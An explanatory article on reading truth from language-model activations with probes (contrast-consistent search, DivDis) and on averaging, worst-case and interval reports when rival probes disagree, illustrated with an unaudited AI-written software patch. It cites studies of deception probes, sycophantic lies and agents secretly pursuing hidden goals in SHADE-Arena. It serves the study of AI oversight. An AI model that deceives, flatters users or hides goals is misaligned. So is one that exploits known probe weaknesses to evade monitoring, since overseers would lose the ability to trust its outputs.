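# Averaging, worst-case and interval reports when candidate truth features disagree

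## What are candidate truth features, and what can be reported when they disagree?

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These lists are the model's activations, and some patterns in them correlate with whether the sentence is true. Researchers try to read those patterns directly because the text a model writes is an unreliable guide to the information inside it. A model trained to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters can't spot.

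A candidate truth feature is a direction or classifier, read from a model's activations, that gives each claim a probability of being true and has behaved like a truth label on every check so far. The checks use trusted labels, meaning true/false answers that people can verify. Several candidates can match every trusted label and still disagree on a new claim, often one that somebody needed help with. One response is to abstain, which means giving no verdict and either leaving the claim open or passing it to a person. One can also take a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, act on the most cautious candidate, or report the range from the lowest probability to the highest.

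### Probes and contrast-consistent search

The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and leaves the model itself unchanged. A linear probe computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for a text $x$, $\theta$ is a list of coefficients of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically $\theta$ is a direction in the space of activations, which is why the literature talks about "truth directions". Given enough trusted labels, finding $\theta$ is ordinary logistic regression.

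Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find it without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). It runs both versions through the model and subtracts from each set of activations that set's own average. Without this step the most obvious difference between the two versions would be the last word. Then it adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the following loss small, averaged over all the questions:

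$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises answers near 0.5. If a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.2 to the "No" version, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85.

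Across ten datasets and five models, CCS reached a mean accuracy of 71.2%. The models' direct answers, rebalanced to split evenly between the two options, reached 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested a sixth model but excluded it from the mean because its training data overlapped with the tests. A more suggestive result came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this result depends on a single model.

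The method's loss does not determine which side of the direction means "true", so a probe that gets everything right scores the same as one that gets everything wrong. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires one bit of trusted information.

### How many features would pass?

That formula has no term for truth, so any feature that gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation will do well on it. The feature could track what the model believes, if it has beliefs. It could also track what people would say, or the opinions of a character in the text, since someone who affirms a claim will generally deny its negation. All of these are useful to a system built to predict human writing. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites earlier work by Joshi and colleagues,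 who argued that models group truthful and untruthful personas together during their initial training, and that the persona a model infers helps explain how its truthfulness carries over between contexts.

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, recognized this problem in 2022 but thought it was manageable. He conjectured that a model consistently represents only a handful of truth-like features. On a random question, it may be useful for the model to represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would call it true. Representing what Bill Gates would think of the answer is rarely useful unless the prompt mentions him. If there are few such features, one can list them by running a CCS-like search, then repeatedly searching for another feature that also scores well but is uncorrelated with those already found. Burns expected one of them to be the model's own representation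 of what is true. Identifying it would then take between 1 and 3 bits of information, where each bit halves the list. He thought even 10 bits, which corresponds to 1,024 candidates, would be tolerable.

Burns also suggested a way to get the last bits of information needed to choose among the features without labels. On questions beyond human knowledge, the feature for "what a person would say" should be near 50/50, because people would say they don't know, while the feature for the model's own belief should be confident. His idea was to find such questions and keep whichever feature still gives confident answers. This seems right where people know they are ignorant, but much weaker where they are confidently mistaken, since the human-opinion feature will then be confident too. Burns granted that a third kind of feature, what a deceptive AI system would say, would be harder to separate, and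 he offered only a rough sketch for that case.

One objection is that language models are very good at role-play, so the list might include hundreds of coherent viewpoints that overlap in complicated ways, with no guarantee that the majority is right. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued similarly in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and various famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Both sides accept that a model can represent many viewpoints, but they disagree about how many it computes on an ordinary question when nothing in the prompt calls for them. This is an empirical question.

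In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tried to count the candidate truth directions. He ran CCS for 20 rounds, forcing each new direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. Accuracy barely fell. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from about 92% to 91%. Mixtures of good directions were often good too, so Roger estimated that singling one out would take at least 20 bits of information, well above Burns's estimate. He also found that random, untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets when, as with CCS, he was free to choose which side meant "true". This makes 50% the wrong baseline for results of this kind.

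Burns replied that 20 directions needn't be 20 different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clouds in a space with a thousand dimensions, many flat surfaces will divide the clouds, and all of them will sort the statements in the same way. Roger had also found that removing one direction, the line between the average true statement and the average false one, dropped accuracy to about 50%, which suggested to Burns that there was a single underlying feature. His test is useful for deciding what to report, because it counts two directions as one candidate if they give every claim the same probability, whatever the angle between them. Choosing what to report becomes a problem only when the probabilities differ.

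### Probes that learned a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues challenged the premise that few features satisfy the consistency condition. Their first theorem shows that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of questions, $h$, however arbitrary. The probe outputs $h$ on the "Yes" version of a question and $1-h$ on the "No" version. The two outputs add up to one, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the second term is zero too. Their second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that replacing each output $p$ with $1-p$ on any set of questions doesn't change any probe's loss.

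Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that these are existence results, which don't show that training would ever arrive at such a probe or that a linear probe could express it. In the simplest of their experiments, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews, and the label-free methods' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead detected "Banana" perfectly. In a second experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

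A third experiment is closest to the situation considered here. The task was to pick the topic of a short text. The prompt began with worked examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she always answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. It ended with a text she had not yet answered. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, varying only the random starting point. The probes did well on other topics, but when the topic was a company, almost half gave the wrong answer expected from Alice and the rest gave the right one.

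Someone with trusted labels for films and animals, but none for companies, would have had little reason to prefer one group of probes to the other. Two other label-free methods mostly got the company texts right, so the split isn't inevitable. It's also uncertain what the odd probes had learned. Farquhar and colleagues note that a feature that looks like Alice's opinion may be something simpler. In the movie-review version, for instance, it could just track whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's remark matches the one at the end of the prompt.

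### Producing several candidates on purpose

The rival probes in that experiment arose by chance. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) had already described a way to produce rivals deliberately. Its method, DivDis, was developed for image and text classifiers rather than for finding truth in activations, but the problem is the same. Suppose every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the ground will both label the training photos perfectly, but they will disagree about a cow in the desert.

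Lee and colleagues call the set of all such classifiers the near-optimal set. Formally it contains every function $f$ in the class under consideration whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most some small $\varepsilon$. By construction, more data of the same kind can hardly tell its members apart. DivDis samples from this set by training one network with several output heads, each a separate classifier, on a sum of three losses:

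$$\sum_i L_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

$L_{\text{xent}}$ is the ordinary error on the labelled data, and it keeps every head accurate there. $L_{\text{MI}}$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled set, which is where the cow in the desert would appear. Mutual information measures how much knowing one prediction helps in predicting the other. Rewarding disagreement instead wouldn't work, because a head could rely on the same feature as another head and output the opposite answer. Such a pair still has high mutual information, so $L_{\text{MI}}$ penalises it. The optional last term stops a head from giving the same answer for the whole unlabelled set. The two $\lambda$ values weight the second and third terms.

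To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by how far apart the heads' predictions are. A person labels the few at the top, and the head that gets the most right is kept. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with 4 labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

When some of the contested claims have trusted labels, the obvious approach is to use those labels to choose between the candidates, which removes much of the difficulty. For example, anyone can check whether a photo shows a cow. The problem is hard when the candidates disagree only about claims that nobody can check.

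### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The work described so far dates from 2022 and 2023, and the models it used are now old. Later studies have mostly tested whether a truth direction found in one setting still works in another. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false statements above true ones.

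Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes to plain statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the far more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success required only an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar, but the trend across eight models is fairly clear and supports the view that better models represent truth more consistently.

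This consistency has limits. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but did barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. They did just as badly when the user had asked for falsehoods, a setting in which the paper counts a true statement as the lie. A probe trained on these requested falsehoods scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, meaning it usually ranked true statements below false ones. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist in the same model, along a spectrum.

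This bears on the old dispute over numbers. The backwards probe functions differently from the others, which is the kind of difference Burns had asked to see, although producing it required labels. Someone who fitted a probe only to textbook facts would have had no warning that it could not detect flattery.

Small choices in the set-up, such as the layer, prompt or training task, can also leave a researcher with two candidates instead of one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe that was nearly perfect on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" got the negated sentences almost exactly backwards. This problem disappeared by the middle layers. Adding an instruction to judge correctness made the directions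 for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without it. A probe trained on counting over two cities fell to 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on such lists scored 0.82. These problems may well be smaller in larger models.

Label-free search has been less successful. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several newer methods on data with a feature more salient than truth, meaning one that stands out more strongly in the model's representations. For example, they used political statements, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues had hoped that a collection of separately found predictors would include a correct one and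 that combining them would help, but combining them helped only in part.

A feature can also be too weakly represented in the model to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test that defined the "better" of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The label-free method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects a poem's quality to the sun. This is an extreme case, since the preference was deliberately arbitrary. But if truth on some hard topic is similarly weakly represented, every candidate may be wrong, and no way of combining them will correct the error.

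### Three candidates and a software patch

Suppose an AI system has written a software patch that the people responsible don't have time to audit. They have three candidate truth features that have passed every check. For the claim "this software patch is safe", candidate A gives a probability of 0.95, B gives 0.90 and C gives 0.20. (The figures are invented.) Each candidate also has a weight, the share of belief it receives. The weights are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. They must sum to one, and might reflect a preference for simpler features or a track record on trusted labels.

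| Output | How it comes about | Result for "this software patch is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The candidates disagree too much for a verdict | None; the claim stays open or goes to a person |
| Linear pool | Weighted average: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 | 0.785 |
| Most cautious candidate | The plausible candidate that gives the named harm ("the patch is unsafe") the highest probability; here C, with 0.80 | 0.20 |
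| Interval report | The lowest and highest probabilities among the admitted candidates | 0.20 to 0.95 |

Only the linear pool uses the weights. Cutting C's weight to 0.02 and giving the difference to A raises the pool to 0.92. The cautious value and the interval don't change as long as C stays on the list. Removing C raises the cautious value to 0.90 and narrows the interval to 0.90–0.95, so these two outputs depend almost entirely on which candidates are admitted.

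The numbers don't show what C tracks. It may be the only feature that detects a flaw human reviewers would miss, in which case 0.785 is dangerously high. Or it may be the counterpart of Alice and track a character who distrusts all software, in which case acting on 0.20 means rejecting a good patch. Even if we accept 0.785 at face value, whether it is high enough to install the patch depends on how much worse a bad patch is than a delay.

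## How are the candidates averaged, and what fixes their weights?

The figure of 0.785 for the software patch is a linear pool. If the candidates give a claim the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and their weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ add up to one, then

$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

The main alternative, the logarithmic pool, averages log-odds. The odds of a claim are $p/(1-p)$, so A's 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

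$$\log\frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1-p_{\text{log}}} = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A, B and C have log-odds of 2.94, 2.20 and −1.39. Their average with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is 1.85, which converts to a probability of about 0.865.

The logarithmic pool is higher here because, in log-odds, 0.95 is further from an even chance than 0.20 is. A more extreme figure from C would reverse the order. If C gave the patch one chance in a million of being safe, the linear pool would drop only to 0.745, because A and B contribute that much regardless of C, while the logarithmic pool would drop to 0.35. If C gave exactly zero, the logarithmic pool would drop to zero, so a single candidate can rule out a claim.

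In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), equally weighted probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5 pool logarithmically to about 0.03, while their ordinary average, or linear pool, is 0.25. One interpretation is that the logarithmic pool averages the strength of the evidence behind each probability, and it takes strong evidence to reach 0.001. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real-world data, perhaps because it gives low probabilities more influence.

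### What each pool preserves

Most of the theory of pooling is about combining people's opinions, such as those of a panel of climate experts. Theorists list properties that a good pool should have and then work out which formulas have them. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) lists several. Both pools satisfy the easiest one, unanimity, which says that if everyone gives the same probabilities, the pool should give them too.

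Linear and logarithmic pooling differ on claims that have parts. Suppose a patch can be safe, contain an accidental bug, or contain deliberate sabotage. One candidate gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Logarithmic pooling raises each candidate's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies the results for each possibility, and rescales the products to add up to one. This makes the patch 78% safe, although both candidates gave 50%. Merging the two bad outcomes into "unsafe" before pooling gives 50% again.

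In a linear pool, the pooled probability of a claim doesn't depend on which other claims are listed, a property the literature calls marginalisation. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that whoever draws up the list therefore can't use that choice to influence the result. They also present a theorem from the early 1980s that, when there are more than two possibilities, linear pools are the only ones that preserve unanimity and make the pooled probability of each claim depend only on the individual probabilities for that claim. An awkward consequence is that each candidate must have the same weight on every claim. Someone who trusted A more about bugs and B more about sabotage, and set the weights accordingly, could end up with probabilities that don't add up to one.

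The advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether we update the candidates' probabilities before or after pooling them. Suppose the patch is flagged by an automated scanner that flags unsafe patches four times as often as safe ones. This divides the odds of safety by four. The linear pool gives 0.63 if we update each candidate first and 0.48 if we pool first, while the logarithmic pool gives 0.61 in either order. A pool with this property is called externally Bayesian, and *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that the logarithmic pool has it whenever the weights add up to one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no formula can have both this property and marginalisation. It also cites critics who doubt that this matters, since a pooled opinion isn't any one person's belief and so needn't behave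 like one.

For rival truth features, a better answer is to update the weights, because the scanner's flag is evidence about the candidates as well as about the patch. The linear calculation was inconsistent because it held the weights fixed. C had given the patch an 80% chance of being unsafe and A had given it 5%, so a flag was much more likely under C than under A. Updating on the flag raises C's weight from 0.20 to 0.41 and lowers A's from 0.50 to 0.35. The linear pool is then 0.48 in both orders.

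*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues against fixed weights with an example. A man asks two professors for some probabilities and, because he suspects that many professors are eccentric, includes a question about whether Nixon was an extraterrestrial. If one professor gives this any chance, the man will ignore that professor's other answers. The right weights are then 0 for that professor and 1 for the other, but someone who had set the weights beforehand and pooled only the answers of interest would never find this out. Trusted labels provide the same kind of test for candidate truth features.

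Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can represent a group fairly but has little to recommend it as a way to get at the truth. When everyone relies on the same information, they favour geometric (or logarithmic) pooling. Candidates that read the same activations also share their information, but the argument assumes people who hold opinions on one question. Linear pooling fits the case where exactly one candidate tracks the truth and nobody knows which, because the ordinary rules of probability then make the probability that a claim is true the weighted average of the probabilities the candidates give it. Logarithmic pooling makes more sense when the candidates are several noisy readings of a single feature. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, likewise hold that no pooling strategy works for every occasion.

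### Weights as prior times fit

If the weights are degrees of belief about which candidate is right, Bayes' rule fixes how they should respond to trusted labels:

$$w_i \;\propto\; \pi_i \times \prod_{j=1}^{m} q_i(y_j)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is candidate $i$'s prior weight, set before anyone looks at the labels. The product measures how well the candidate fits the $m$ trusted labels, where $q_i(y_j)$ is the probability it gave to the correct answer $y_j$. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results makes the weights add up to one.

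A simplicity prior sets $\pi_i$ in proportion to $2^{-K_i}$, where $K_i$ is the length in bits of the candidate's shortest description, so each extra bit halves the weight. This prior is appealing because averaging requires some prior and simple hypotheses have done well in other settings.

If all the candidates give the same probabilities to all the trusted labels, their fits are equal and cancel, so the candidates keep their prior weights.

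If two candidates, X and Y, tie in this way and Y's description is 5 bits longer, Y's weight is 1/32 of X's. Suppose someone then checks a claim to which Y assigned probability 0.95 and X assigned 0.10, and it turns out to be true. The odds shift toward Y by a factor of 9.5, or about 3.25 bits, so X's lead shrinks from 32 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. A second label like this would put Y ahead. This is why DivDis uses its few labels on the examples where its classifiers differ most.

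In practice, "matches every trusted label" usually means that a candidate was on the right side of 0.5 each time, which is a looser condition than giving identical probabilities. Suppose that on 100 labels one candidate always gives the right answer 0.95 and another always gives it 0.90. Both match every label, but the first gains 7.8 bits over the second, so its relative weight grows about 220-fold. That gap may reflect only how strongly the researcher regularised each probe. It would be sensible to make the candidates equally confident on the claims they all get right before computing weights this way.

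### Is the true candidate the simpler one?

When the candidates fit equally well, the pool is only as good as the prior, which is very sensitive to description length. In the patch example, C's weight of 0.2 against A's 0.5 means that C's description is only 1.3 bits longer than A's. If it were 5 bits longer, with A and B keeping their proportions, the pool would rise from 0.785 to 0.92. Five bits is less than it takes to store one letter of plain text, and the choice of programming language, or of how finely to round a probe's coefficients, can easily change a description's length by more than that.

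All linear probes on one layer have the same number of coefficients, so counting coefficients can't distinguish them. A penalty has to apply to something else, such as large coefficients or extra steps between the activations and the answer. Whether any of these penalties favours truth is an open question.

In an exchange with Burns about CCS, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if a model represents truth linearly, reporting it is much simpler than almost any way of faking it, and ordinary training with labels and a preference for simplicity should find it about as well as a label-free search would. The main question is whether "report the truth" is simpler to read off than "use everything you know to predict the answer people will give". He thought there was a better than even chance that it is, at least for some time after models pass human level, but he had no clear picture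 of why claims about things people don't understand would have a very simple representation.

Burns replied that future models would probably represent truth in much the way that models of the time represented sentiment, which researchers could already read with a linear probe. He put the probability at 75–80%, mostly because he thought that if the representation were not already simple, a suitable prompt or a change in training could easily make it so. He also didn't want to rely on simplicity alone, and hoped to add requirements until only one feature met them all.

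The human imitator could instead have the shorter description. A model trained on human text constantly predicts what a person would say, but may rarely have to work out what is true on questions beyond human knowledge. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented little more than what a person would call true. The model's better knowledge might also be stored in a form with little connection to language, as a chess program's is, so a candidate would need extra machinery to translate it. If the imitator's description is 5 bits shorter and it assigns a false claim 0.95, while the true candidate assigns it 0.10, the linear pool is 0.92.

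Mistakes in the trusted labels, which people supply, can make this worse. Each mistaken label that the imitator predicts with probability 0.95 and the true candidate with probability 0.10 moves the odds 3.25 bits towards the imitator. A few such labels would be enough to leave the true candidate with very little weight.

### When no candidate is right

Using these weights in a linear pool is called Bayesian model averaging. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes each model's weight as the probability, given the training data, that the model is correct. This assumes that one of the models is correct. If none is, the weights still concentrate on the single candidate with the best average score as labels accumulate.

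Stacking drops the assumption. It chooses the weights that make the combined forecast do best on labels held back from training:

$$\max_{w} \; \sum_j \log \sum_i w_i\, q_i(y_j)$$

Suppose half the labels concern films and half concern companies. X assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 on films and 0.3 on companies, while Y assigns it 0.3 and 0.8. X has a slightly better average, and after 100 labels Bayesian model averaging gives it 99.7% of the weight, so the pool is nearly as bad as X on companies. Stacking gives X 55% and Y 45%. The combined forecast puts 0.63 on the right answer for films and 0.53 for companies, and it scores better overall than either candidate.

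Stacking is better than Bayesian model averaging when every candidate is partly wrong and the labels show where. If all candidates gave the same probabilities to every trusted label, stacking cannot choose between weightings, because they all score equally well. Bayesian model averaging can still take its weights from the prior, but they are only as good as that prior.

### What the linear pool guarantees

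The linear pool has one firm guarantee, which concerns the log score. This score gives a forecast a penalty of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to the right answer. The penalty is 0.32 bits when $p$ is 0.8 and 6.6 bits when $p$ is 0.01.

Let the true candidate have weight $w$ and give the right answer probability $q$. The pool is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $wq$, so the pool gives the right answer at least $wq$. Therefore

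$$\log_2\frac{1}{p_{\text{lin}}} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{q} + \log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

The pool loses at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than the true candidate, where $w$ is that candidate's weight. In the patch example, suppose C is the true candidate and the patch is unsafe. C gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.80 and loses 0.32 bits, while the pool gave it 0.215 and loses 2.22 bits. The difference is 1.90 bits, within the limit of 2.32 bits for C's weight of 0.2.

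The logarithmic pool has no such limit, because of the veto. Suppose the true candidate has weight 0.8 and gives a true claim probability 0.95, while a rival with weight 0.2 gives it a probability of one in a million. The logarithmic pool then gives the claim 0.40, compared with 0.76 for the linear pool. A more extreme rival could push the logarithmic pool arbitrarily close to zero.

With feedback, the linear guarantee becomes much stronger. Suppose each claim gets a trusted label after the forecast, and the weights change by Bayes' rule before the next one. The probabilities that the pool gives to the successive right answers then multiply out to

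$$\sum_i \pi_i \prod_j q_i(y_j)$$

This is again at least as large as the true candidate's own term. So the total extra loss over all the questions, however many there are, is at most the same $\log_2(1/\pi)$, where $\pi$ is now the true candidate's starting weight. If three unsafe patches arrive in a row and the candidates give the same probabilities each time, the pool's extra losses are 1.90, 0.38 and 0.04 bits. C's weight is already 0.74 after the first patch.

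Without feedback, as with claims that nobody can check, the weights never change, and the pool can incur the extra loss again on every question. Over a thousand such patches, the extra loss would total about 1,900 bits instead of 2.32.

The guarantee holds against every candidate on the list, including the human imitator, but it doesn't help if the true candidate is missing. It is also measured in bits, which don't reflect how much damage a mistake does, and one installed patch can do damage that no later change of weights will undo.

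### The duplication problem

Equal weights, the seemingly neutral choice when there is no good reason to prefer one candidate, make the average depend on how many versions of each candidate the search finds. For the patch, they give an average of 0.683. If the search had found C ten times, in slightly different versions, the equal-weight average over the twelve candidates would be about 0.32. The patch would then be rated probably unsafe instead of probably safe, without any new evidence about it. The logarithmic pool has the same problem, falling from 0.78 to 0.33.

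This can easily happen, because a search from many random starting points will repeatedly return whichever candidates are easiest to reach. In the experiment with 50 CCS probes, almost half of the probes followed Alice's opinion on companies. An equal-weight average of them would have depended on how many starting points happened to lead to each answer.

A simplicity prior doesn't stop near-copies of a candidate from adding weight, because ten near-copies have descriptions of about the same length and each gets a full share. Grouping the copies and splitting one share among them fixes this. If ten versions of C get weight 0.02 each, the pooled value stays at 0.785.

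Deciding what counts as a copy is harder. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 16 kinds of deception on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, by contrasting honest and dishonest instructions. They then measured the correlations between the probes' scores. Six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, so they were close to being the same detector. The researchers found four groups of probes, and the counterfeiting probe was alone in its group. It would have 6% of the weight in an equal-weight average of the 16 probes, but 25% if each group had an equal share.

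Correlations between candidates help identify duplicates only when measured on the contested claims. On the trusted claims, all candidates that match every label will look like duplicates, whatever they track. Measuring correlations on the contested claims doesn't require labels, but someone must still choose how correlated two candidates must be to count as one, and that choice can change the average as much as the prior does.

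### What averaging has done for real probes

Direct tests of averaging rival truth features are hard to find. The nearest experiments combine detectors that researchers built for the same purpose.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, took a weighted average of a linear probe's probability and the probability the model gave when asked directly. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both long out of date, on three question datasets, and chose the weight for each using 500 labelled examples. The average beat the probe in 4 of 6 model-dataset pairs. The largest gain was on science questions with GPT-J, where accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. On the other two datasets the gains were 0.3 percentage points or less. Averaging helped because the probe and the direct answer tended to be unsure about different questions. The labels used to set the weights came from the same datasets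 as the test questions, and people with contested claims don't have such labels.

A single probe used across all datasets can do worse than probes chosen for each one, as Natarajan and colleagues' results show. Their baseline probe had a mean AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The probe with the best average performance on a validation set reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the baseline, but the choice relied on the test results. On artificial data where the type of deception was known beforehand, the matching probe beat the baseline in 12 of 16 cases. Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialised probes but didn't test it, so none of these figures measures an averaged probe. If the right probe changes between settings, an equal-weight average would dilute its contribution in every setting.

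The most recent evidence on averaging is from October 2026. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on up to about 153,000 labelled transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Two of its four designs fit a separate probe at each of six layers and average the outputs with equal weights. The other two read the layers together and can learn how they interact. The probes were tested on SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. On most of the larger models, all four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the probes that read the layers together reached 0.98, against 0.89 for the averaged linear probes and 0.94 for the averaged small neural networks. Equal-weight averaging can therefore come close to a richer probe, but not reliably. The comparison did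 not include a single-layer probe, so it is unclear how much the averaging itself contributed.

The Kimi K3 result also shows that a crude simplicity prior can strongly favor the worse detector. The larger of the two richer designs detected better than the six linear probes, but it has 8.1 million coefficients and they have about 43,000 in total. A prior that penalized each coefficient by even one bit would put the richer probe about eight million bits behind. The training labels couldn't make up the difference, since each can add on average at most one bit over a coin flip.

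All of these experiments treat the detectors as noisy readings of one target. Averaging works well then because independent errors partly cancel. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But features that track rival meanings of truth don't err independently. A feature that tracks what people would say is wrong wherever people are wrong, and averaging in more versions of it gives those mistakes more weight.

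It can be hard to tell which situation one is in. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models to recognise answers given under an instruction to lie. On the largest model (27 billion parameters), the probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on simple factual questions. On a dataset where the model's answers contradicted its own estimated beliefs, it scored 0.147, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Both datasets are labelled "deception", so someone might reasonably have averaged probes from the two. Because the weights in a pool can't be negative, pooling can dilute a backwards probe but can't reverse it.

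## What does acting on the most cautious candidate guarantee?

An average can be far from the figure given by the one candidate that is right. If C is right about the software patch, the risk is 80%, but the linear pool gives 21.5%. Acting on the most cautious candidate avoids this underestimate by using C's figure alone.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue for acting on the most cautious candidate by imagining a committee. Its members hold different theories about the world, all equally compatible with the data, and one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging their estimates of harm amounts to a vote, which goes wrong if the correct member is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate avoids this problem because it is always at least as high as the correct member's.

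For the patch, the highest estimate is C's 0.80, so the risk is at most 80% whichever candidate is right. That isn't much help. But if C had put the risk at 0.08, the highest estimate would be B's 0.10, and the people responsible could install the patch knowing that the risk was at most 10%.

Some theories are more plausible than others, and a long enough list will include one that predicts disaster from every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the maximum probability of harm only over plausible theories, judging plausibility by Bayesian weight (prior times fit). The difficulty is doing this without excluding the correct theory. In their framework, a theory assigns probabilities to the data and gives each proposed action a probability of harm. Candidate truth features fit this description if we treat the trusted labels as the data and "the patch is unsafe" as the harm.

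### The bound for independent data

The first result, Proposition 3.3, estimates risk as the harm probability under the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. For the patch, the products are 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for A, 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 for B and 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.160 for C. C has the largest product, so the estimated risk is 0.80.

The proposition applies when observations are independent and come from the same distribution. After enough observations, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. This is because the true theory eventually outweighs every other theory, so if another theory still has a larger product of weight and harm probability, its harm probability must be larger than the true one.

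This doesn't establish how much data is enough. A more serious problem for truth features is that the proof assumes every theory predicts the data differently, because otherwise the true theory might never outweigh the others. Candidates that give the same probabilities to every trusted label violate this assumption. Suppose C is right but has a weight of only 0.02, with A at 0.68 and B at 0.30. The products are now 0.034 for A, 0.030 for B and 0.016 for C, so the rule selects A and puts the risk at 5% when it is really 80%. More labels on which the candidates agree will never correct this error.

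### A bound that doesn't need the truth to win

The later propositions drop both assumptions. They require only that the true theory start with some weight, and they rely on a proof that this weight is unlikely to fall close to zero.

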